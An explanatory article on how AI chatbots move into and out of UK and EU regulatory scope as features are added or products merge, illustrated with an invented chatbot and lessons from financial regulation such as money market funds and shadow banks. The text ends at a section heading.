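# How AI capabilities cross regulatory perimeters when products merge

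## What a regulatory perimeter is and how a product comes to cross one

A regulatory perimeter is the legal line between the services, firms or activities that owe duties to a regulator and those that do not. The phrase is most common in finance. In Britain, the perimeter marks out the financial activities for which a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Government and Parliament decide what falls inside it, as the FCA explains in its March 2026 perimeter report. A minister quoted in an HM Treasury meeting record (2025) described that choice as finely balanced. Parliament gave the FCA powers over access to cash, for example, but not over other banking services, so the FCA cannot act on requests to protect those too.

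Chatbots have brought the same problem to online services. Companies now build them into social networks, search engines and messaging apps, and chatbots that began as separate apps now include search and sharing features.

Lawmakers make three choices when they set a regulatory perimeter. They write a scope test, the definition a court or regulator applies to decide whether a service is inside the perimeter. They attach duties to whatever passes the test, and they name a competent authority to enforce them. Some of the resulting rules, called activity-based rules, constrain one activity regardless of who carries it out. Others, called entity-based rules, constrain the combination of activities inside one firm.

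Four laws matter most for chatbots in Britain and the European Union:

- The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share content, search services and services that publish pornography to protect people, above all children, from illegal or harmful material.
- The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online intermediaries, with the heaviest falling on very large online platforms and search engines (VLOPs and VLOSEs), which the European Commission designates once they reach 45 million average monthly users in the EU.
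- The EU's Digital Markets Act places competition duties on "gatekeepers", the few large firms whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers.
- The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI models and AI systems themselves, graded largely by risk.

The three choices are closely connected in the Online Safety Act. Its competent authority is Ofcom, the communications regulator, which has estimated that more than 100,000 services fall in scope. Its central scope test, in section 3, covers any "user-to-user service", meaning an internet service through which one user can encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared there. The service must also have links with the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of UK users. The duties follow from this definition. Providers must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and give people an easy way to report it. A House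 of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

A chatbot that passes this test therefore takes on duties that Parliament wrote with another kind of product in mind. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026) points to the risk assessment, in which a provider must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread through the service. This requirement makes sense for a feed of posts, but it is much less clear what it means for a private conversation between one person and a machine.

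### Covered services with uncovered parts

A service or firm can be only partly inside a regulatory perimeter. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* gives the example of a company website that mostly sells the company's own goods but also has a customer forum. Only the forum is in scope. The Act also excludes some kinds of content on services that are otherwise in scope, including emails, text messages, comments on the provider's own content and one-to-one live voice calls, but not one-to-one video calls. Similarly, the FCA's *Perimeter report 2018/19* noted that authorised firms also carry out activities that need no authorisation, over which the FCA has more limited powers.

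For chatbots, the important line is the definition of "user-generated content" in section 55 of the Online Safety Act 2023, because the duties of a user-to-user service apply to that content. A bot can count as a user only if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and the provider of the service does not control it. The law firm Taylor Wessing therefore concludes, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, that what a social network's own chatbot writes is not user-generated content. The network may have to consider the chatbot in its risk assessment, but it is doubtful that it must do anything about a particular answer. Ofcom (2026) takes much the same view of one-to-one exchanges. Unless the chatbot searches the internet or users can share its output with each other, the illegal content and children's safety duties do not cover that output,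 except for age checks for pornography.

Chatbots that users make are harder to classify. Some sites let people write a persona, which the site's language model then plays for anyone who opens it. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) treated everything such a persona produces as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson finds this questionable, because user-generated content must be something another user may encounter, and a private chat has only one human in it. The statute gives some support to both views. If the persona is a "user", then the person chatting with it is "another user" and Ofcom's reading holds. But the site runs the model that writes every word, so one can also argue that the provider controls the bot and the persona is therefore not a user.

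A perimeter gap arises when a law's perimeter leaves out a risk that the law was meant to control. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the UK's culture and digital department, describes one such gap. The Act already covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, but not standalone chatbots that do neither, so two chatbots of similar risk can come with different protections. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to close the gap. Rei-Anderson doubts that "loophole" is the right word, because on this view the Act is built to limit the spread of content between people, and harm from a private conversation is a different problem that its drafters did not have squarely in view. Moving the perimeter would fix a gap, but if the Act's duties fit chatbots badly, it would bring them under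 rules that do little for the people using them.

### Models, systems and services

The word "chatbot" covers three things that the law often treats separately. A model is the trained part, consisting of an architecture and the numerical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. An AI system is a model plus whatever else makes it usable, such as an interface, standing instructions, filters or a connection to a search index. A service is what a person signs up for and uses, and it may contain an AI system as one feature among many.

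The first two definitions follow *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), in which Sun, Parker and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the boundary between model and system was ambiguous in much of this material, and that definitions of systems were about twice as common as definitions of models. The AI Act draws a similar line. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

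Where the boundary falls can decide who is liable. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority had the opposite problem in 2023, when it blocked the ChatGPT service partly over personal data used to train the underlying model. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures, but the model may have kept what it learned from that data.

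The four laws apply to different things. The AI Act covers AI models and systems, the Online Safety Act and the DSA cover services, and the Digital Markets Act covers large firms through the platform services they run. One product can fall under several of these laws at once because, according to Recital 119 of the AI Act, an AI system may be an online intermediary service, or part of one, as defined in the DSA.

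### Three mergers and one chatbot

Products merge in three main ways. A company adds a regulated function, such as search or sharing, to an AI product. The operator of a regulated service adds an AI feature to it, or a developer offers one model through several products. Tansy, an invented chatbot, can go through all three.

Tansy starts as a standalone chatbot. Its maker trained the model and built the app around it. The model answers questions from its parameters, without looking anything up. Conversations are private, and Tansy cannot produce pornography. In Britain it is outside the Online Safety Act altogether, however many people use it, because it meets none of Ofcom's three tests. In the EU it is an AI system under the AI Act. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, has sole charge of enforcing that Act against Tansy's maker, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)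 gave the office responsibility for most systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model.

**Adding search and sharing.** The maker now connects Tansy to the live web. The app sends the user's question to a search index, collects text from several pages and gives that text to the model along with the question. This is a modest technical change that leaves the model's parameters as they were, but it has large legal effects. On Ofcom's reading in the 2024 letter, a generative AI tool that lets people search more than one website or database is a search service, so Tansy's maker must assess risks, reduce them and provide a way to report illegal material. Under Recital 119, a chatbot that searches in principle all websites and combines the results into one answer can also be an online search engine under the DSA. Some doubt remains about chatbots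 that rely on someone else's search engine. Taylor Wessing asks whether such a chatbot controls the search function enough to be a search service, or is only a customer of one.

Tansy next adds a share button, which turns a saved conversation into a page that other users can open. This makes Tansy a user-to-user service. Under section 3, having the function is enough, even if nobody uses it and however little of Tansy's content other people could see. Since Tansy also has search, it becomes what the Act calls a combined service and owes both sets of duties. A more limited social feature might not have changed Tansy's status, because the Act exempts services whose users can only comment on, rate or "like" the provider's own content.

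**Joining a social network.** A large social network then licenses Tansy and gives it an account that people can message privately or call into a public thread. The network is now the host service. Tansy's model is again the same, but the system around it has new inputs, such as the posts in a thread, and a new audience. The network was already a user-to-user service, so its own status under the scope test does not change. Tansy becomes covered as part of the network, because a chatbot that forms part of a covered service falls under the Act's rules, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025).

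Whether the duties cover what Tansy writes is a separate question. If Tansy produces a defamatory joke or a fake photograph in a private window, Ofcom would treat that output as outside the main duties, because a bot that the network controls wrote it and only one person saw it. If that person posts it to the network, it becomes user-generated content and is treated the same as anything a human made. Ofcom relied on this kind of distinction when it investigated X over images from the chatbot Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

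In the EU, the rules for an embedded chatbot also depend on the size of the network that hosts it. If the Commission has designated the network as a very large online platform (VLOP), Recital 118 of the AI Act places the embedded system under the risk-management framework of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under the 2026 regulation, regulators first examine the chatbot through the network's DSA risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. These extra DSA duties would not apply to the same chatbot on a smaller network.

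Finally, Tansy's maker sells access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A British savings firm uses it to build an investment adviser, and a European travel company uses it to build a trip planner. Each buyer writes its own instructions and interface, and neither changes the model's parameters.

The savings firm has probably crossed into the FCA's perimeter. In its March 2026 report, the FCA says general-purpose chatbots are outside the perimeter, even when people ask them about money, and that their users cannot turn to the Financial Ombudsman or the deposit and investment compensation scheme. A language model deployed specifically to give financial advice is likely inside it. A person could ask Tansy and the adviser the same pension question, get nearly the same answer, and have a route to redress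 in only one case.

Under the AI Act, the trip planner also moves from the AI Office's sole supervision to a national authority's, because the travel company, not Tansy's maker, built the system. The Commission still supervises the model. If Tansy's maker later bought the travel company, the planner would return to the AI Office's sole supervision without any change to its code, because the model and system would again come from one corporate group.

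## Why activity moves to the unregulated side: the evidence from finance

Tansy crossed several regulatory perimeters without anyone trying to avoid a rule. Financial regulators have decades of experience with firms and customers that do have a reason to prefer to be outside the perimeter. The economist Charles Goodhart called this the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argued that rules with real force tend to penalise firms inside a perimeter relative to those just outside, so business flows outwards.

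*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues, 2009), which Goodhart co-wrote, sets out the argument in more detail. An effective rule stops a firm from doing something it would otherwise choose to do, which usually lowers its return on capital. Substitutes outside the perimeter then offer better returns, and customers and investors move to them. Regulated firms follow their customers by opening connected businesses there, as commercial banks did before 2007 with off-balance-sheet investment vehicles.

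In a crisis the flow reverses. Trouble usually starts in the unprotected sector, whose depositors and lenders rush to move their money to the protected one. The unprotected firms must then sell assets quickly at low prices. This spreads the losses, so a perimeter can contribute to the crash as well as the boom.

Britain went through this cycle in the 1970s. "Fringe banks" outside the main banking controls provided much of the country's property lending, and they collapsed with the property market in late 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue, the Lifeboat, for the sounder ones. Since the Bank had felt obliged to save them, it made sense to bring all banks inside the perimeter, as the Banking Act 1979 did.

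However, a firm has no reason to move to the unregulated side when the rules make it more profitable, either by making customers trust its product more or by keeping competitors out.

### A worked example

Suppose two chatbots are identical except that one is inside a regulatory perimeter. The rules add *c* = £5 a month to the cost of using it, including any higher price and the nuisance of age checks and refused requests. Each user values the rules' protection at *p* a month. Switching chatbots also takes effort, equivalent to *s* = £2 a month when spread over the time a user expects to stay.

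A user inside the perimeter leaves when the saving minus the lost protection is greater than the cost of moving (*c* − *p* > *s*). With these numbers, that means users who value protection at less than £3. A user outside returns when *p* − *c* > *s*, which means they value protection at more than £7. Anyone who values it at between £3 and £7 stays where they are, whether inside or outside.

Now suppose a scandal raises the value that everyone puts on protection by £5.

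| User | Value of protection before | Choice before | Value of protection after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £1.00 | Leaves | £6.00 | Stays outside |
| Ben | £2.50 | Leaves | £7.50 | Returns |
| Cara | £4.00 | Stays inside | £9.00 | Stays inside |

Ana now values protection at more than it costs, but the difference is too small to justify moving back, so users like her may stay outside the perimeter permanently.

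If the rules cost £4 instead of £5, Ben never leaves. If moving costs 50p instead of £2, all three users leave in calm times and all three return after the scandal. So easier switching increases movement in both directions. This matters for chatbots because building one into an app people already have open makes switching almost effortless.

### Money market funds

The best-documented case of activity leaving a perimeter involves American savings accounts. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, the accounts people use for payments, and required the Federal Reserve to cap interest on savings. Many people then blamed bank failures on excessive competition for deposits.

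The caps, known as Regulation Q, had little effect for three decades because market rates were below them. In 1936 the US government was paying less than 0.25% on Treasury bills, its short-term debt, while banks could pay savers up to 2.5%. By 1966 Treasury bills paid nearly 5%. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) describes banks offering free toasters and umbrellas to keep their customers.

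Small savers could not easily get the market rate, because a Treasury bill cost at least $10,000 and most other short-term debt cost more. Money market funds gave them access by pooling many people's money, buying short-term debt and passing on the interest, minus expenses. The first fund opened in 1972. Most funds kept their shares at a steady $1 and let customers write cheques, so they looked much like bank accounts.

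Some bankers thought that money market funds were illegally taking deposits. In 1979 the Justice Department disagreed, as Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) recounts. The department called cheque-writing a "formality" and reasoned that a fund's customers were not depositors but shareholders, exposed to changes in the value of its investments. This test depended more on the product's legal form than on how people used it, and it left the funds outside the banking perimeter.

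Money market fund assets rose from $4 billion at the end of 1977 to $235 billion in November 1982, and the timing suggests that the caps on savings rates were a large part of the reason. Cook and Duffield found in *Money Market Mutual Funds* (1979) that funds grew by about $0.5 billion a month when they paid roughly one percentage point more than the cap, and by more than $2 billion a month in early 1979, after the gap had widened. In 1976 and early 1977 the funds had paid well below the cap, yet few customers left. That fits the worked example, in which a small gap is not enough to make people move.

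Other evidence points to causes besides the caps. Institutions held an estimated 54% of fund shares at the end of 1978, and large ones could already buy short-term debt directly. They used funds because pooling money lowered costs and spread risk. The average individual account in one survey was $11,905, enough to buy a Treasury bill. Cook and Duffield concluded that the funds were both a reaction to regulation and a lasting financial innovation.

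In December 1982 Congress let banks offer an account with no interest cap, and many banks at first paid well above the rates on money market funds. Cook and Duffield (1998), in *Money Market Mutual Funds and Other Short-Term Investment Pools*, report that fund assets fell by $67 billion, more than a quarter of the total, by the end of 1983. The funds started growing again once banks cut their rates, and by mid-1986 they had recovered the whole loss, so the caps on bank interest could not have been the funds' only advantage.

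Congress could instead have brought the funds inside the banking perimeter. Paul Volcker, then chair of the Federal Reserve, wanted them to hold reserves as banks did. Congress refused after the funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that the funds were different enough from banks. The SEC regulated them as investments, and a 1983 rule restricted the maturity and credit quality of what they could buy.

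**The run in 2008.** The steady $1 share price made the funds vulnerable to runs. If a fund's investments lose value, the first customers to leave still get $1 a share and the others absorb the loss, so everyone has a reason to withdraw first. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Reserve Primary Fund announced that its shares were worth less than $1 because it held Lehman debt.

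Investors withdrew about $310 billion that week from prime funds, which can buy company debt as well as government debt. That was around 15% of those funds' assets, according to *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Treasury then offered a temporary guarantee of fund shares, and the Federal Reserve lent to banks so they could buy assets from the funds.

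This was only partly the reversal that Goodhart described. Much of the money went to funds that held only government debt, and these funds were also outside the banking perimeter. Investors wanted safe assets and did not need a bank to provide them. The rescue fits the theory better, because the government had to protect a business it had chosen not to regulate as a bank, much as the Bank of England had done in 1973.

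**Later reforms created new lines within an already regulated industry.** In 2010 the SEC required money market funds to hold more assets that they could sell quickly. In 2014 it also required prime funds for institutions to let their share price move with the market, while prime funds for individuals and government funds could keep the $1 price. Between April and October 2016, just before the deadline to comply, institutional prime funds lost 75% of their assets, while retail prime funds grew by 46% and government funds also grew.

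The 2014 rules also let a prime fund charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if its easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. When the pandemic hit in March 2020, some investors may have left early to avoid these measures. Institutional prime funds lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks, and the Federal Reserve stepped in again. The SEC (2023) removed the power to suspend withdrawals, raised the minimum holdings of easily sold assets and made institutional prime funds charge a fee when investors withdraw more than 5% of assets in a day.

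### Mortgage lending after the financial crisis

The money market fund story shows that rules can push activity out, but it does not separate the effect of rules from that of other changes at the time. A study of American mortgages comes closer to doing so. After 2008, regulators tightened the rules on banks, while lenders that take no deposits, often called shadow banks, were largely exempt. At the same time, online lenders were making it easier to apply for a loan. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) examines how much each change contributed to the near doubling of shadow banks' share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015.

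The economists used federal records to identify the lender and the borrower's characteristics for mortgages across the country. They added interest rates, credit scores and whether borrowers repaid, using data from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages. They also collected figures on banks' capital and on the lawsuits banks had settled after the crisis.

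To measure the effect of regulation, they used four changes that affected some places more than others:

- Banks had to build up more capital.
- Regulators became stricter about counting mortgage servicing rights, the right to earn fees for collecting loan payments, as capital.
- Banks faced lawsuits over their earlier mortgage business.
- Some lenders got a new supervisor when the Office of Thrift Supervision closed.

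The economists then compared places where local banks were heavily exposed to a change with places where they were not. In all four cases, banks retreated more where they were more exposed, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In Buchak, Matvos and colleagues' slides on an early version of the study, shadow banks' share grew 6.5 percentage points more in a county with average exposure to the lawsuits than in a county with none. Controlling for big banks' market share in each county reduced the estimate by about two-thirds. Some of the original effect may therefore reflect other differences between counties with many big banks and the rest. But if big banks faced most of the lawsuits, the control also removed part of the real effect.

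The team measured the effect of technology by comparing online lenders with other shadow banks, since bank rules applied to neither. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest, which suggests that borrowers were paying for convenience.

Finally, the economists built a model of how borrowers choose lenders and removed each change in turn. In the model, regulation accounted for roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for 30%. The estimates in an earlier draft were about 55% and 35%. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons between places.

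The pattern extends beyond mortgages to large corporate loans that groups of lenders make together. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019), a lecture by one of the study's authors, cites research showing that non-banks' share of this funding rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014, and that they stepped in most where banks had to hold more capital. Such a shift is not always harmful, since lending outside banks can spread funding across more sources (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*).

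### Telling arbitrage from commercial change

The mortgage study uses the "regulatory arbitrage" of its title in a broad sense. In the narrower sense, the term means moving or redesigning an activity to avoid a rule. A mortgage company that was never a bank and grew because banks retreated did neither. The boundary problem can therefore arise even when no one intends to avoid a rule.

Suppose the chatbot outside the perimeter in the worked example is also better for reasons unrelated to the rules, and Ana values the improvement at £4 a month. Without any rules, there would be no extra cost and no protection to lose, and she would still switch because £4 is more than the £2 cost of moving. If she valued the improvement at £1, she would switch only because of the rules.

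Researchers need indirect evidence because no one can observe the same market with and without the rules. The finance cases suggest four things to look at.

| Evidence | What happened in finance | What would suggest arbitrage by a chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Institutional prime funds shrank by 75% in the months before the 2016 deadline | It removes a feature just before a duty takes effect |
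| Place | Shadow banks grew most where local banks faced more constraints | It removes the feature only in the country with the duty |
| Who moves | Institutions that could already earn market rates also used money market funds | Only the users whom the rule affects switch to another version |
| Repeal | Funds lost $67 billion when banks could pay market rates, then recovered | It restores the feature once the duty ends |

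None of these is conclusive alone. A company might remove a feature in one country because few people there use it. Internal documents explaining the change would be the most direct evidence of intent.

By these tests, Tansy's first two changes look commercial. Adding web search and a share button brought it inside the Online Safety Act, and a company trying to avoid the Act would have left both out. Selling access to the model was also an ordinary way to make money. Arbitrage would look more like a social network moving its chatbot into a separate app only in Britain, shortly after Ofcom began enforcing a new duty on embedded chatbots.

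A company's reason for crossing the perimeter matters when lawmakers consider moving it. A company that left to avoid a rule will probably look for the next way out. Brunnermeier and colleagues warn that this contest between companies and regulators makes rules steadily more complex without making them harder to evade. A company that crossed because customers wanted a feature has a reason to keep the feature and accept the duties.

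**How far the finance evidence applies to AI.** The movement from regulated to unregulated products that Goodhart describes could be strong for chatbots. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise putting a boundary where people are unlikely to substitute a product on one side for one on the other. The line between a standalone chatbot and the same model inside a search engine separates close substitutes, because the two can give nearly identical answers. Users also may not know which version protects them. In the worked example, someone who does not know about the protection behaves as if its value were zero, so even a small added cost can lead them to switch to the unregulated version.

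The reverse flow in a crisis is less likely to carry over to AI. Money market investors ran because those who left first got $1 a share at the expense of those who stayed. A person who stops using a chatbot does not impose a similar loss on the remaining users. A scandal might send people to a safer product, but they would not have the same reason to hurry.

Bank rules and online safety rules also have different purposes. Bank regulators mainly want to keep important institutions from failing, so they may welcome risky business going elsewhere. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London, British bank regulators were relieved. Online safety rules protect the people who use a service, and if those people move to an unregulated chatbot, they still face the risk.

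### When the rules stop a launch

In the mortgage study, shadow banks only partly replaced the banks' lending, so some of that lending probably disappeared. Technology companies can respond similarly by not offering a product at all. *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) identifies two boundaries, one between regulated and unregulated firms and one between states with different laws. A company can launch a feature in one state and hold it back in another.

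In June 2024, Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to make those devices work with competitors' products, and said this could weaken users' privacy and security.

The European Commission had designated Apple's iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, but not its Mac operating system. Mac users in the EU could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024, when it also reached American iPhones, but EU iPhone users had to wait until spring 2025 for the same features.

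The comparison is imperfect. Translation may explain some of the wait, because the iPhone release in the EU coincided with support for French, German, Italian and Spanish. But Mac users in the EU were already using the features in English, and Apple could have offered iPhone users the same. Apple also opposed parts of the Act, so it had an interest in blaming the Act for the delay.

Meta's delay involved a different law. In June 2024 the company postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to hold off training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta said the assistant would be second-rate without that data. In March 2025 it launched a text-only version, using a model that it said it had not trained on EU users' data. The regulator's request had therefore not made a launch impossible.

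In both cases the rules, or the companies' objections to them, seem to have delayed and changed products without keeping them out permanently. Europeans still had AI assistants during the delays, because competitors such as ChatGPT were already available. These two cases may not be typical, because Apple and Meta announced their delays and both had disputes with European regulators to publicise. A small developer that leaves the EU out of a launch may never explain why, so it is hard to tell how often rules have this effect.

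## Rules for activities and rules for firms

In both of the main finance cases, rules bound banks, and the business moved to companies that were not banks. An obvious remedy is to write the rule for the activity itself, so that it binds anyone who carries it out. Bankers and regulators often put this as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". For chatbots, a rule on age checks, for example, would apply equally to Tansy as a separate app and inside a social network.

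Rules for activities work well when an activity is dangerous in itself. But a firm that combines several activities could be dangerous even if it follows the rule for each one.

### How to classify a rule

People use the terms "activity-based" and "entity-based" loosely. Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, offer a more precise test. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) classify a rule by its calibration, meaning the facts that determine how strict it is. The strictness of an activity-based rule depends on one activity alone, while that of an entity-based rule depends on more than one part of a firm's balance sheet, so the entity-based rule limits how the firm combines activities.

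A cap on loan-to-value ratios is an activity-based rule. A 90% cap limits the loan on a £200,000 home to £180,000, whatever other business the lender does.

A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The minimum depends on the size and riskiness of the bank's loans, so the rule links the bank's funding to its lending. Suppose the minimum is 8% of the bank's loans, with mortgages counted at half their value and business loans at full value. A bank with £1 billion of mortgages needs £40 million of capital. If it adds £500 million of business loans, it needs £80 million, but the loan-to-value cap on its mortgages stays the same.

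In practice, an activity-based rule may not bind everyone who carries out the activity. Borio and colleagues point out that loan-to-value limits may apply only to banks, which leaves room for regulatory arbitrage. Regulation Q had the same weakness because it did not bind money market funds. Lending also moved away from banks under the entity-based capital rules in the mortgage study. Changing the type of rule will not keep business inside a perimeter unless the rule also covers the firms that would pick the business up.

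Official labels can also mislead. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, described its approach to investment funds as activity-based. But Borio and colleagues class a minimum holding of easily sold assets as entity-based, because it depends on a fund's whole balance sheet. By that reasoning, the SEC's 2010 reform of money market funds was also entity-based.

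### When each kind works better

An activity-based rule is better when the activity itself creates the risk and a regulator can constrain that activity without considering the rest of the firm. For example, if a payment service goes down, its customers cannot pay, however healthy the provider's finances are.

An entity-based rule works better when a firm's failure would bring down its activities. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and make loans that borrowers repay over decades. Taking deposits is fairly safe if the bank keeps the money in cash, and long-term lending is fairly safe if shareholders fund it. Combining the two creates a liquidity mismatch, because the bank may owe money before it can collect it. Funding most of the loans with borrowed money also creates leverage, so a small fall in the value of the loans can wipe out the shareholders' stake. Borio and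 colleagues say this is why entity-based rules are at the core of financial regulation.

Regulators can combine rules for activities with rules for firms, as they do when they cap loan-to-value ratios and also set capital requirements. Each kind of rule covers a weakness of the other, which the IMF (2014) illustrated with a grid of firms and activities. A rule for one type of firm doesn't cover an activity that moves to another type of firm. A rule for the activity still applies after that move, but not when firms switch to an activity that no rule covers.

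Chatbots can fall outside either kind of rule. A law covering only social networks would not apply to a companion chatbot that moved into its own app. A law that covers search does not apply to a chatbot that answers the same questions from its parameters, as Tansy did at first.

### The trouble with "same activity, same regulation"

The slogan began in the financial industry, according to a speech by Fernando Restoy, then chairman of the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, to a European Parliament working group. Banks used it to complain that technology companies offering payments faced lighter rules. Some regulators liked it because they expected it to reduce arbitrage. Restoy (2021), in *Regulating fintech*, replied that two firms can carry out the same activity and create different risks. If one lender uses its shareholders' money and another uses its customers' deposits, only the second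 can suffer a run by depositors, so only the second needs bank-style rules.

Borio and colleagues find two further problems. "Risk" might mean the failure of one activity, of several activities or of a whole firm. Starting from "same activity" also means assuming that an activity-based rule is the answer before asking which risk matters. Borio and colleagues suggest "same risk, same AB (or EB) regulation", where AB means activity-based and EB means entity-based.

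Supporters of the slogan may accept this. In *How level should the regulatory playing field be*, a comment on Restoy's speech, the financial regulation lawyer Salem asks whether the two sides are partly arguing about different things. A bank could accept that it needs capital rules because it takes deposits, and still object if a competitor's payment service has weaker security standards than its own.

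Borio and colleagues show that activity-based rules need not treat all competitors alike, though many people expect them to. A regulator might set one standard for everyone to protect each provider's customers, but to protect the whole system, it should demand more of the providers whose failure would do the most damage.

Suppose payment providers must restore a failed service within four hours, but any provider that handles more than a fifth of all payments has only one hour. The one-hour limit puts large providers at a competitive disadvantage, but it is still activity-based because it depends only on a provider's share of payments. A small payment provider owned by a huge retailer would have four hours.

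A size threshold does not therefore make a rule entity-based. The test is whether the rule takes account of what else the firm does.

### Entity-based rules for big technology firms

Restoy wanted more entity-based rules for the largest technology firms. These firms generally need a licence to offer payments, loans or investments, and they already follow activity-based rules on consumer protection and money laundering. He found little difference between those rules and the ones for banks, although supervisors may enforce them more strictly against banks. Adding more activity-based rules would therefore achieve little.

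The remaining risks come from how these firms combine their businesses. The BIS calls the mechanism a data-network-activities loop. A firm with many services collects data on its users and uses it to improve and tailor new services. The new services attract more users, who generate more data. Carstens, Claessens and colleagues warned in *Regulating big techs in finance* (2021) that such firms can grow very quickly in financial services by using data from online shopping and social media.

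Restoy proposed duties that apply across a whole corporate group. Some would require the group to keep its services running, especially the cloud computing that banks rely on. Others would limit in advance how the group uses data, bundles its services and decides who may join its platforms. Competition authorities mostly act after a firm has misbehaved, and by then the damage to the market may be irreversible.

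*Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022) develops two designs for regulating technology groups in finance. It rejects a third, banning them from the sector, because a ban would lose the benefits of new technology and reduce competition.

The first design, segregation, puts a group's financial businesses in a holding company with its own capital requirements, and regulators control that company's dealings with the group's other businesses. In the strictest version, called ring-fencing, the financial companies cannot share technology with the rest of the group and can share very little data.

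China has adopted part of this design. A group that controls at least two kinds of financial institution, above certain sizes, must put them in a financial holding company. Non-financial business can make up no more than 15% of that company's assets.

Segregation is fairly simple to supervise, but internal barriers may fail in a crisis, when customers and lenders treat the group as one firm. A strict ring-fence could also have much the same effect as a ban if the group's main advantage is shared data and technology, because the group may no longer have a reason to offer financial services.

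**Inclusion.** The second design lets the businesses stay connected but makes the parent company responsible for the connections. Regulators would identify groups with large financial businesses using several thresholds, such as 20% of the group's assets or revenue, or $5 billion of assets. Passing any one of them could be enough. The parent would then have to:

- record which data its companies share and why, and get users' informed consent when data passes between the financial and other businesses;
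- map how its companies depend on each other's technology, and test what would happen if a shared service failed;
- identify conflicts of interest, for example where a shopping site profits from sales that the group's own lender finances.

Inclusion keeps more of the benefits of combining services, but it is harder to supervise and could overburden a group whose financial business is small.

Both designs could be applied to chatbots, though neither is about them. Suppose the social network buys Tansy's maker. Under strict segregation, Tansy would stay in a separate company with no access to the network's private messages or profiles. Under inclusion, Tansy could use them, but the network's owner would have to document the data sharing, get users' consent and show what would happen to the network if Tansy failed.

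Segregation also creates a new regulatory boundary inside the firm, and regulators have to police movement across it. Inclusion avoids this because the parent has the same duties wherever in the group it puts the chatbot.

### The case for activity-based rules

The United States has tried entity-based rules for financial firms other than banks, with little lasting effect. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 and gave it the power to place such firms under Federal Reserve supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* reports that the council has designated four firms for this supervision and that all had lost the designation by 2018. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018) lists the removals of GE Capital in 2016 and of the insurers AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

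The council's policy has since changed with each administration. Its 2019 guidance put addressing risky activities first and made designating individual firms a fallback. The 2023 guidance dropped that order. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's proposed *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) would restore it.

The proposal repeats two reasons from 2019 for looking at an activity across the whole market. This approach avoids putting a few named firms at a disadvantage, and it leaves the work to the agencies that already regulate the activity, which usually know more about it. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), consumer and environmental groups object that the change would make it harder to designate firms that threaten financial stability.

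Designation had stalled even without the change. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations had not met in the five years reviewed, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. Officials said nobody had proposed a company to designate. An entity-based rule that depends on officials naming firms one at a time can exist for years without binding any firm. A numerical threshold, such as the Digital Services Act's 45 million users, leaves officials less discretion.

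Chatbots add another reason to favour activity-based rules. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the injury is the same whatever else its maker sells. An entity-based rule for the largest technology firms would miss a small company whose only product is a companion chatbot. Restoy himself prefers activity-based rules for consumer protection, because he sees no good reason to protect the customers of one kind of provider less than those of another.

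The difficulty with rules for activities is defining the activity. As Tansy's changes showed, a small feature can bring a chatbot within Parliament's definition of sharing or search.

### Sorting the rules that apply to AI

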